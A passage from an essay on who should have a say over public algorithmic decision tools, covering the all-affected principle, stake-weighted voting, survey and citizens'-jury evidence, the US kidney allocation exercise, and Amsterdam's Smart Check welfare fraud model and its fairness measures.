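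A say of that kind would do less for a minority that loses every vote. People can tolerate losing if they can expect to win some of the time, but claimants face the same majority whenever the benefit comes up, and most of that majority has little at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three voters and three proposals. Each proposal greatly affects a different voter, who supports it, and slightly affects the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so each voter loses on the one proposal that greatly affects them. If each vote counts in proportion to how much the proposal affects the voter, all three pass.

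The three voters could also have traded votes, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say such bargains are one way existing democracies protect minorities. Low turnout can also help. In their example, a 40% minority that cares a great deal wins because many of the others stay at home. If the whole minority votes, turnout among the majority has to fall below two-thirds. For a group that makes up 5% of voters, about 95% of everyone else would have to stay at home, and so small a group has few votes to trade. This argument therefore requires more than the others do, since a group that may only speak, or only appeal, can still lose every time.

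### Whom the principles admit

These reasons leave open who should have the say. A democracy cannot settle this by a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, observes that most states include people who share a territory or a history. He thinks this makes sense only because such people usually affect one another, so he concludes that the effects are what matter. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This includes people whom a law affects but does not bind, such as foreign fishermen affected by a country's quota on its own fishermen.

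Goodin thinks the usual version of the principle, which includes everyone the decision actually affects, is incoherent because nobody can know who those people are until the decision is made. If the welfare office let only the people it investigates vote on the threshold, 300 applicants would have a vote at 0.2 and 30 at 0.8, so the office would have to know the threshold before it could hold the vote. Goodin would instead include everyone any possible outcome would affect. In a choice between 0.2 and 0.8, this means at least the 270 applicants with scores of 0.3 or 0.6, whom the office would investigate at one threshold but not the other. It also means the people who pay for the benefit, the landlords who may lose rent, and a grandmother abroad to whom a claimant sends money.

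If people may also propose new options, there is no obvious limit on who counts as affected. Goodin accepts that the ideal would mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since this is impossible, he suggests that people could at least be compensated under international law for harm caused by other countries' decisions.

Arash Abizadeh (2008) argues for a narrower test in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*. He claims that coercion always invades people's independence, because it subjects them to someone else's will. Democrats hold that a state may coerce people only if it justifies this to them through a process in which they can take part as free and equal persons. It is not enough for the state to work out what they could reasonably accept. Border controls coerce foreigners with fences, police dogs, detention and deportation. A state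 therefore lacks democratic legitimacy when it controls its borders alone, unless foreigners have also had a part in giving it that right. Abizadeh says that this argument does not need the all-affected principle.

In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, David Miller objects that keeping someone out is prevention, not coercion. He argues that prevention may restrict a person's freedom, but need not undermine their autonomy and gives them no right to a democratic say. Abizadeh (2010) defends his view against this objection in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Ludvig Beckman also thinks that people should have a say in the power to which they are subject, but in *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2023) he takes this power to be de facto authority, roughly the power of a body whose rules people in practice treat as binding. He applies the idea to workplaces, clubs and families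 as well as states. Such authority may not reach far beyond a state's territory. In *Authority and Coercion Beyond the State?*, Beckman (2024) disputes two arguments that states wrongly subject migrants to their power when they penalise the companies that carry them.

This disagreement matters most for people outside the border. If a tool scores foreigners who apply for visas in their own countries, then on Miller's view a refusal only prevents them from entering, while Abizadeh thinks they are owed a part in setting the rules. The disagreement matters much less for the people ICE's tool scored, since even someone who accepts Miller's distinction can agree that locking a person up is coercion. The narrower test also leaves out some people inside the border. A tool that ranks people for supported housing forces nothing on those at the bottom of the list, though some of them may sleep outside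 as a result.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, which makes having a say a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. People with no stake get no power, and equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a general election. The table applies the three principles to a fraud tool and a border tool.

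| Person | All affected interests | All subjected to coercion | Power in proportion to stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit claimant | A say | A say, since the office can demand documents and recover money | Large share |
| Claimant's landlord | A say | None in this decision | Smaller share |
| Taxpayer | A say | A say, since the state compels payment | Small share |
| Person in immigration detention | A say | A say | Very large share |
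| Foreigner refused a visa | A say | A say for Abizadeh, none for Miller | Large share |
| Citizen whom migration hardly touches | A say, if it touches them at all | A say, as someone bound by the same state | Very small share |

In the border case, only the citizen can vote in the election that authorises the tool, which conflicts with all three principles. But they may not all require giving the detainee a vote. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, list other forms of influence, such as a right to speak before a public body, representation by an organisation, or a duty on officials to review how a decision affects outsiders. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. When a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the fault may turn out to be something else, such as a violation of their basic rights.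 In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin himself suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them.

### Working the proportional rule

Suppose that 50 claimants and 950 taxpayers have to choose between the thresholds 0.2 and 0.8. One vote each gives the claimants 5% of the power. Now give each taxpayer a stake of 1 and each claimant a stake of 20. The claimants' stakes add up to 1,000 and the taxpayers' to 950, so the claimants have 1,000/1,950 of the power, or 51%. With a stake of 10 they would have 500/1,450, or 34%. In general, if each claimant's stake is s, their share is

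50s / (50s + 950) = s / (s + 19),

which passes one half when s passes 19. The last column of this table gives the number of taxpayers whom the claimants would have to win over if they voted as a block and everyone took part.

| Stake of each claimant | Claimants' share of power | Taxpayers they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 451 |
| 10 | 34% | 226 |
| 20 | 51% | 0 |

Even with a 51% share, the claimants would lose by 960 to 990 if two of them sided with the taxpayers. A 34% share would still help them, because it halves the number of allies they need. But whoever sets the stakes largely determines the result. An office that wanted the threshold of 0.2 could accept the proportional rule, set the claimants' stake at 10 and be fairly confident of winning.

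The stakes are hard to set fairly because they depend on what happens to the people the tool selects. A claimant's stake might be 2 if the office phones about a missing payslip, but more than 50 if it stops payments for two months. Stakes also depend on which options are being compared, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure them separately for every pair of options. A claimant with a score of 0.3 has a lot at stake in the choice between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, but little in the choice between 0.5 and 0.8, since neither threshold would lead to an investigation.

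Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their rule with a small theorem. Let I(x) be a number for how well a person's interests do under option x, and let f be a function that makes a gain count for more if the person who gets it is worse off. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total of f(I) always wins. Votes for x are weighted by what each voter would gain from x over y, and votes for y by what each voter would lose, so counting the weighted votes is the same as comparing the two totals. Because the rule ranks every option by its total, it also avoids cycles, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

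If f is the square root, a claimant who falls from 100 to 81 drops by one unit, from 10 to 9. A better-off taxpayer who falls from 400 to 361 also drops by one unit, from 20 to 19. The two get equal votes, although the taxpayer's loss is about twice as large. Another choice of f would favour the poor by more or by less. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge this. They think that stakes have to come from a theory of justice, and that a measure that ignores justice will sometimes work against it.

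This is awkward when an office and claimants disagree about what is just, because they will then disagree about the stakes as well. The rule still narrows the dispute, because people who cannot agree on a threshold may well agree that a claimant has more to lose than a taxpayer, which is enough to show that equal votes are unfair to claimants. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that people's power must increase with their stakes but need not be exactly proportional to them. They also explain that a vote is still needed after the stakes are measured, because a person's stake shows how much the choice matters to them but not which way they would choose. Some claimants might want the stricter threshold, to protect the fund.

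In a small body, even a generous voting weight can give a member no influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. A majority is four of the seven votes. Any two of the larger voters can reach it without the small one, while the small voter and one larger voter have only three votes, so the small voter can never change the outcome. A government that set up an oversight board with one vote for claimants and two for each of three departments could truthfully say that claimants held a seventh of the votes, even though their vote could never affect a decision.

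People have also used arguments about stakes to exclude the poor. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that older voting systems excluded people without property partly on the ground that only taxpayers were concerned with political decisions. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but worried that it might give people who paid more tax a larger voice. Angell and Huseby reply that the strength of an interest does not depend on the sum of money involved. A billionaire may have less at stake in a large investment than a few poor people have in a place essential to their way of life. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people because more decisions affect them. Their answer is persuasive only if whoever measures the stakes agrees with it, and money is much easier to measure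 than a way of life.

### Boundaries, spokespeople and second votes

Critics of inclusion ask who would decide which people count as affected. The government usually will, and it could define the group to suit itself, for instance by counting only current claimants and leaving out people whose payments it has just stopped. This boundary problem is real, but it applies just as much to national borders, since no electorate voted itself into existence. Legislatures do sometimes define the affected group for a particular decision. Jauhar and colleagues cite India's 2013 land acquisition law, which requires the consent of 80% of affected families before the state acquires land for private companies for public purposes. A legislature could likewise define the affected people before an office buys a tool, so that the office does not choose who gets a say.

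Ben Saunders would leave the electorate as it is and limit what it may do. In *Defining the demos*, he argues that a group may run its affairs for its members' benefit but should not be allowed to impose harm on outsiders, just as individuals may not injure others. This suits the border case, where foreigners are unlikely to get a vote soon. It is less helpful with the fraud tool, because any threshold harms somebody and the group's members still have to decide how much harm to accept.

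A related complaint is that the phrase "affected people" favours whoever complains most visibly. Taxpayers lose money to fraud, and a tool that recommends release affects the victims of any crime that follows. The principles already include both groups, but they change how a large number of small interests compares with a small number of large ones. Suppose that 1,900 taxpayers share the cost of fraud instead of 950. Each now has half as much at stake, so their stakes still add up to 950 and the claimants keep their 51%. Under one person, one vote, the claimants' share would fall from 5% to 2.6%, although neither the harm to them nor the total loss from fraud had changed. Future crime victims are harder to include, because nobody knows who they will be. Claimants who are committing fraud also have a stake in a high threshold, because it helps them get away with it. A theory of justice would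 presumably give that stake no weight, but at the time of the vote nobody can tell which votes to discount.

Even a well-defined group may have no obvious spokesperson. A claimants' association may be led by people who have claimed for years, while most applicants need help for a few months. Himmelreich's warning that the worst-off have the least time to take part also applies here. How much a spokesperson's representativeness matters depends on the reason for including people. If an office wants to learn how claimants live, it needs varied informants more than elected ones, and even a badly chosen spokesperson can report a useful fact. If the aim is to protect people from domination, each of them must be able to object, whatever the association thinks. But if an association casts votes on behalf of a minority, its members need some way to remove its leaders, who would otherwise hold power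 over claimants without being accountable to them.

Some of the people these tools score cannot speak for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give such a person's share of power to a trustee, whoever is most likely to take proper account of that person's interests. For a child, the trustee is often a parent, but when a hotline worker uses the Allegheny tool to decide whether to investigate that parent, the trustee should probably be someone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that taking away prisoners' vote is usually unjustified, because prisoners keep a stake in many political decisions, especially those that will affect them after release.

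The hardest objection for claimants to answer is the government's argument that they have already voted, and that a second vote on the threshold would count them twice. One answer is that democracies often give people a second say. Town residents vote in both local and national elections, and, as Fung and Gray note, a school's parent–teacher association is normally open only to that school's parents and teachers. People don't generally regard those parents as having voted twice. But most people live in a town and many have children, so most people can have such a second say at some point, whereas most taxpayers will never be claimants.

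Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a stricter answer in 2014, which Angell and Huseby describe and reject. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. If each of the 1,000 people has ten points, and every claimant puts five on the threshold while every taxpayer puts a quarter of a point, the claimants have 250 points out of 487.5, again 51%. That leaves the claimants only half their points for schools, roads and everything else. Officials don't have to measure people's stakes, because people reveal them by how much influence they give up on other decisions.

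The scheme has a serious flaw in a society with many decision tools. A poor family might face a fraud tool, a housing tool and a child-welfare tool in the same year and have to divide its points among them, while a taxpayer with one strong interest could put all ten points on it. Angell and Huseby would instead set a person's weight on each decision separately, by how much that decision affects the person. This treats the family better, but it loses the scheme's answer to double counting and again requires an official to measure the stakes.

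### The claim in writing on AI alignment

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, also addresses this dispute. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats an AI system as an agent and the people it should serve as its principals, much as Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies as agents. The system can go wrong because its formal objective poorly represents the real one, because people cannot see or check what it does, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. Alignment is therefore a matter of degree and can differ from one principal to another. A fraud tool with a threshold of 0.2 may be well aligned with the welfare office and badly aligned with claimants.

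LaCroix divides the principals into "shareholders", who create, deploy, use, regulate or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups can overlap, and LaCroix expects the most consequential failures where they do not. This division helps describe the dispute in the welfare office but does not settle it. In economics, a principal is someone who has delegated something. The government delegated the selection of cases to the tool, but the claimants delegated nothing, so calling them principals assumes the authority they are asking for, which still has to be justified. The two groups are also too broad for public decisions. An elected government and its vendor are both shareholders, though only the government has a mandate, and the stakeholders include the broader public, whose interests may conflict with the claimants'.

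Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed in 2025 that alignment should mean the fair treatment of claims. As LaCroix summarises the proposal, people need to agree only on a procedure for choosing values, and if that procedure is inclusive, transparent and fair, the system may count as aligned even though they still disagree about the result. A claimant could then accept a threshold of 0.5 as the outcome of a fair process while still thinking it too low. Democratic authorisation is meant to achieve much the same, but this proposal also requires the people the system affects to regard the procedure as legitimate. A group that loses every general election might not regard the elections as legitimate, even if everyone has one vote.

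Giving affected people a say does not guarantee a just outcome. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, not necessarily with justice. LaCroix makes the more practical objection that people with more power and expertise will have more influence over any real procedure, and that even a fair procedure does not fix poor proxies or make an opaque system transparent. For example, claimants and officials could sit on a panel as equals, agree on a threshold of 0.5, and still get a tool that sends investigators back to the district they have always investigated most.

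## Finding out what affected people want

Whether claimants get a vote, a seat on a panel or only a hearing, someone has to find out what they want, and the answer depends a good deal on how they are asked. In November 2025 the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,050 British adults for Nesta, a research foundation. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 34% opposed the use of AI in social care and 29% supported it. That autumn Nesta also held small discussion groups about one such use, a tool called Magic Notes that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83% of the members of the public who took part felt positive about it.

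Both results may be accurate. Poll respondents were asked about a whole service, and some may have imagined a machine deciding who gets care. The groups considered a note-taking tool, heard what its developer does to limit errors, and knew that social workers have to check its summaries. An official could cite either figure as evidence of the public's values.

| Method | What people receive | What they give back | How it can mislead |
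| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion survey | Short questions and little background | Percentages or average scores | People may not have to give anything up, and averages hide small groups |
| Paired comparison | Two cases or two factors side by side | Choices, which an analyst turns into weights | The analyst's formula may not match how people reason |
| Deliberating panel | Evidence, witnesses and time to talk | A vote, with reasons and conditions | Few people take part, and the organisers choose what they hear |

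### Claimants, and what others think claimants want

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three surveys with 3,249 participants. The first is the American survey of 36 trade-offs described above. Its 987 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and 20% of them claimed welfare. The researchers told them that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest guessed how the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would answer.

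On average, people accepted 2.4% more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' scores were 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. In the second survey, of 1,462 people in Britain, 48% of whom received Universal Credit, the gap was 5.7 points.

Non-claimants overestimated claimants' enthusiasm for AI by 6.4 points in America and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British survey paid three pence for each guess within five points of the right answer. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' enthusiasm by 4.8 points in America but were only 0.9 points off in Britain, which could be chance. British non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, expected to claim soon or knew a claimant did not guess detectably better. An office that hires former claimants may therefore learn how claiming works without learning what current claimants would choose.

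The third survey asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs, so nobody could express a dislike of AI itself. Claimants gave slightly less weight than non-claimants to wrongful rejections, and only about half as much to speed. Their caution in the earlier surveys therefore probably did not come from a greater fear of wrongful rejection. They may care less about speed, or distrust AI for reasons the surveys did not cover. Telling British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant did not detectably change their preferences. The third survey also gives weaker evidence that only non-claimants misunderstand the other side, because claimants clearly underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants.

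These surveys also show how much people's answers can depend on details in the question. British participants accepted 5% more wrongful rejections for each week saved, twice the American rate, but the British survey gave the normal wait as four weeks and the American one as eight. Measured against the length of the wait, all three surveys give about the same rate, roughly 0.2% more wrongful rejections for each 1% of the wait saved. People seem to have judged a week against the wait they had just read about. An office that applied the American figure to a benefit with a two-week wait would allow 2.4% more wrongful rejections to save a week, when respondents might have accepted 10% more.

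Tuning a tool to average opinion would mostly mean tuning it to non-claimants. In the American sample they outnumbered claimants by four to one, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'. The gap between the two groups, about six points on a scale of 100, is modest and would change a yes-or-no decision only where opinion was fairly evenly divided. But the gap went the same way in every trade-off, so an office that always followed the average would keep erring in the same direction. Sympathetic non-claimants who tried to correct for this would probably not go far enough, since they overestimate how much claimants like the tool. The office also could not use these answers to set a threshold for fraud investigations, because Dong and colleagues asked people to weigh wrongful rejections against speed, not missed frauds.

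Other surveys measure which values people are afraid of losing. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) gave 1,460 American adults a short text about a tool used in child welfare or in pretrial release. Some read only a description of the tool. Others also read that it was biased, that officials could not see how it reached its results, or that it replaced human contact. Participants rated their feelings about the tool, their trust in it and its effect on the quality of services, each from −10 to 10. Bias lowered these ratings by 1.3 to 1.6 points, lack of transparency by 0.8 to 1.1, and loss of human contact by 0.4 to 0.8. The order of these effects was the same among liberals and conservatives.

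People objected to bias even when they did not expect the tool to affect them, which is encouraging for claimants who need allies. The study is less useful for choosing between values, because each participant read about only one failure and did not have to decide how much transparency to give up for less bias. The ranking may also partly reflect how alarming each text was. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the American public.

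### Turning paired judgements into weights

Paired comparisons make people choose between factors. One widely used version is the analytic hierarchy process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Participants compare two factors at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a participant is asked what should decide who gets a kidney. They judge urgency to be three times as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as living near the donor hospital. They also judge survival to be twice as important as living near the hospital. The analyst puts these judgements in a table, where each number is how many times as important the row's factor is as the column's.

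| | Urgency | Survival | Nearness | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Nearness | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.11 |

Dividing each entry in the first column by the column's total, 1.5, gives the weights. The judgements are consistent (three times two is six), so the other columns give the same weights.

People's judgements often conflict. If this person had said that urgency was only twice as important as nearness, each column would give different weights. The standard solution, which *Use of the Analytic Hierarchy Process for Medication Decision-Making* applies to diabetes drugs, is to calculate the table's principal eigenvector. If A is the table of judgements, this is the list of weights w for which

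Aw = λw,

where λ is the largest number that makes this possible. With consistent judgements, λ equals the number of factors, here 3. With the conflicting ones it is 3.14, and the weights are 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19. Analysts use the amount by which λ exceeds 3 to measure the inconsistency, and by the usual rule they would ask this person to think again.

A consistent set of answers may still misrepresent someone's views, because the method assumes that a factor is equally important in every case. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Ten used rules that simple weights cannot express, such as counting a factor only above a certain level. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some of those six said more information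 about the patients might change their choice.

People also sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between the same pairs of imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals hardly ever changed their answers when almost everyone preferred the same patient, but when opinion was divided, 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 404 people, found rates of 6% to 20%, with more changes when the choice was harder. Over the sessions, some participants came to rely on fewer factors, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

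A list of choices doesn't show whether someone changed their mind after reflection, which an office should respect, or because they were tired, which it should ignore. Random changes largely cancel out among thousands of participants, but they matter more if only 40 patients take part. Most participants in these studies were members of the public choosing between imaginary people, and real patients who have thought about the question for years may change their answers less. The studies also described patients by traits such as past crimes and drinking, which a government may have no right to consider even if most people want it to.

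### The 2022 kidney exercise

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, planned to replace its categories of kidney patient with a points score. In early 2022, it used the analytic hierarchy process to find out how much each factor should count. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people compared eight factors in pairs. Of these participants, 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% were patients, and 1% were the general public or others. The rest were other medical, laboratory and organ-recovery professionals. Most of the "patients" had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so even this group contained few people still waiting for a kidney.

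Participants ranked medical urgency highest and living near the donor hospital lowest. The exercise described an urgent case as a patient who can no longer have dialysis. Several participants added comments that no single weight could capture. They wanted nearness to count more for lower-quality kidneys because these tolerate long journeys less well.

Anyone who found the exercise on OPTN's website or at one of its meetings could take part, and Larkin warns the kidney committee that it is "not a public opinion survey". When every participant counts equally, the results lean towards the views of hospital professionals, so Larkin also reports results that weight six groups equally. The weighting could matter, because an earlier British study, *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (2012), found that health professionals cared less than patients did about a close tissue match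 and more about whether a patient had dependants.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how pooling can decide who gets a kidney. Suppose professionals give a factor a weight of 0.10 and patients give it 0.30. Averaging by head count, with 65 professionals for every 10 patients, gives

(65 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30) / 75 = 0.13.

Giving the two groups equal weight produces 0.20. Suppose Ana gets full marks on this factor and 40% on everything else, while Ben gets nothing on this factor and 60% on everything else. With a weight of 0.13, Ana scores 0.48 and Ben 0.52, so Ben gets the kidney. With a weight of 0.20, the scores are reversed and Ana gets it, even though neither patient has changed and nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

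Giving each group equal weight may not protect patients, because the effect depends on who defines the groups. In the real exercise, four of the six groups consisted of professionals. If everyone except the patients wanted 0.10, pooling all participants by head count would give about 0.12, and weighting the six groups equally would give only 0.13. The sixth group, the general public and others, had about four members. Equal weighting gave each of them roughly 65 times the influence of a hospital professional, so one unusual participant could noticeably change the result.

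OPTN's patient committee discussed the results in March 2022 (OPTN, *Patient Affairs Committee Meeting Summary*, 2022). One member had struggled to rate waiting time because the exercise seemed to oversimplify it. Another said the committee did not represent people on the kidney waiting list, and others agreed. The committee asked to do the exercise again because members thought the discussion would change their rankings.

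### Panels that deliberate

A deliberating panel gives people that discussion before they answer. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, divides a citizens' assembly into learning, deliberation and decision-making phases. Citizens' juries are similar but smaller. In 2019 two juries, in Manchester and Coventry, considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population, according to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). Over five days, the jurors questioned expert witnesses and chose between three imaginary systems. The most accurate gave no explanation, the least accurate explained everything, and the third was in between.

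Of the 36 jurors, 33 chose the most accurate system for matching kidneys to patients. Only 8 chose the most accurate one for deciding whether an offender should go into a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted, and 15 chose the one that explained everything. Jurors thought that an offender could learn from an explanation, and that biased data was a greater danger in criminal justice. One group said of the kidney decision that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is true of the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient the system passes over might well want to know why.

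The choice of witnesses may have influenced these votes. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a transplant in the kidney scenario. In the criminal justice scenario, they heard from experts who would use such a system but not from anyone it might be used to judge. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scenarios harder to compare. They also contrast their results with a survey of 170 doctors, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI, but that survey did not ask the doctors to give up any accuracy. Surveys can also ask for this trade-off, so deliberation may not be the main reason for the difference. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants set a slider between interpretability and accuracy, and they also put accuracy first.

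A jury that resembles the whole population may contain none of the people a tool affects. If 5% of residents claim a benefit, a randomly chosen jury of 18 will have no claimants about 40% of the time. In its work on Magic Notes, Nesta avoided this problem by holding separate sessions for 36 people who receive social care. Of these, 75% felt positive about the tool, compared with 83% of the general public, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The discussions were more informative than the percentages. People receiving care were more likely to point out that social workers' handwritten notes also contain mistakes, and they wanted to help test and review the tool's summaries.

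Learning about a tool also changes what people think of it. Nesta's participants worried less about the risks of Magic Notes than they had about the same risks in AI generally, although some of that drop must come from being asked about one tool instead of AI as a whole. Nesta's *Public AI assurance*, which covers this project and a similar one, reports that taking part increased people's trust in public sector AI. Better information is a good reason to trust a tool more, but it also means that by the end a panel no longer thinks like the public it represents. People who receive a letter from the welfare office have not spent a day learning how its tool works, so they may not accept the tool's decision even if a panel voted in favour of using it.

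Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) argue in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* that there are several publics with competing interests, so they would not try to extract a single public view. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, officials might care most about accuracy and defendants about false positives. The researchers want these groups to hear each other's reasons, and perhaps write a proposal together, even if they never agree. This would show a government office where the groups disagree, which an average would hide, but it would not give the builder a number to put in the software.

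Panels can also record objections that do not fit on any scale. A British public dialogue on AI in local government, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, asked participants for their conditions and "red lines" as well as their hopes and concerns. In such a dialogue, a claimant who thinks it wrong to single people out by statistics could say so directly, rather than express the objection as a threshold such as 0.99.

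## Consultation that the government may ignore

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and interest groups advised Amsterdam's welfare department to stop developing Smart Check, a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The department changed some of the tool's settings, carried on, and ran a live pilot in 2023. After the pilot, a politician stopped the project for reasons that partly matched the council's.

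### The city's aim and the council's advice

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) cites a city official's figures that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to do the first screening instead of caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

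The city therefore saw the tool as a service to applicants, but the body that represented them disagreed. Dutch law requires cities to involve claimants in how they run welfare, and from 2016 Amsterdam did this through a Participation Council of up to 15 members. Its founding ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), reserved at least a third of the seats for benefit recipients and the rest for candidates from organisations that represent them. The council could advise on any welfare policy without being asked. The mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, had to weigh this advice expressly, but the ordinance did not require them to follow it or to explain in writing why they had not.

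Officials presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, gives the council's reasons. The council thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth, among other things, as a sign of possible fraud. It also thought the city was processing far too much personal data to find a few irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It objected, too, that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

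The city removed age and some other variables, and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. These changes partly addressed the complaint about discrimination but did little about the other complaints, which were about using such a tool at all. The Participation Council stopped working with the developers. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, told Guo and colleagues that he doubted the whole council would ever have supported the idea. If he was right, no further consultation about settings could have produced an agreement, and the city had to decide whether to proceed without one.

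### The model and its threshold

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. City staff trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that a caseworker can see what raised a score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the tool selected anyone who scored above 0.56.

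By the threshold rule, 0.56 suits someone who thinks a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error, provided that the scores are true probabilities. They probably were not, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose that 7% was the true share among applicants, that the training share was exactly half, and that the two groups were otherwise alike. The odds at a score of 0.56 are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying them by the odds for a 7% share, 0.07/0.93, gives 0.096, a probability of about 9%. An office that investigates at 9% acts as though a miss were about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. On these assumptions, the mix of training cases made a miss count as the worse error, the opposite of the city's apparent view, although nobody had decided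 to make that change.

### Four measures of fairness

The city tested whether the tool treated groups equally, so it had to choose what to equalise. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version of the model. The table below restates them as numbers of people per 1,000 in each group.

| Per 1,000 people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing wrong, not selected | 393 | 226 |
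| Nothing wrong, selected | 137 | 177 |
| Worth investigating, selected | 209 | 354 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 261 | 243 |

Different measures divide these numbers in different ways, and they disagree about which group the tool treated worse.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity: everyone selected, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
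| False positive share: people wrongly selected, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: people wrongly selected, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: people wrongly selected, as a share of those selected | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be investigated than their Dutch counterparts, but investigations of Dutch applicants were more likely to find nothing wrong. Both were true because 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group counted as worth investigating.

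Let r be that share, t the share of those people whom the tool selects, and d the false discovery rate. The tool rightly selects r × t of the group, and for each person it rightly selects, it wrongly selects d/(1 − d) others. Dividing by the share with nothing wrong, 1 − r, gives

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × t × d/(1 − d).

If the city had made t and d equal for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, because r/(1 − r) is about 1.48 for them and 0.89 for Dutch applicants. Only software that made no errors could have avoided this conflict. Label bias may also have inflated the 60%, because that figure comes from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

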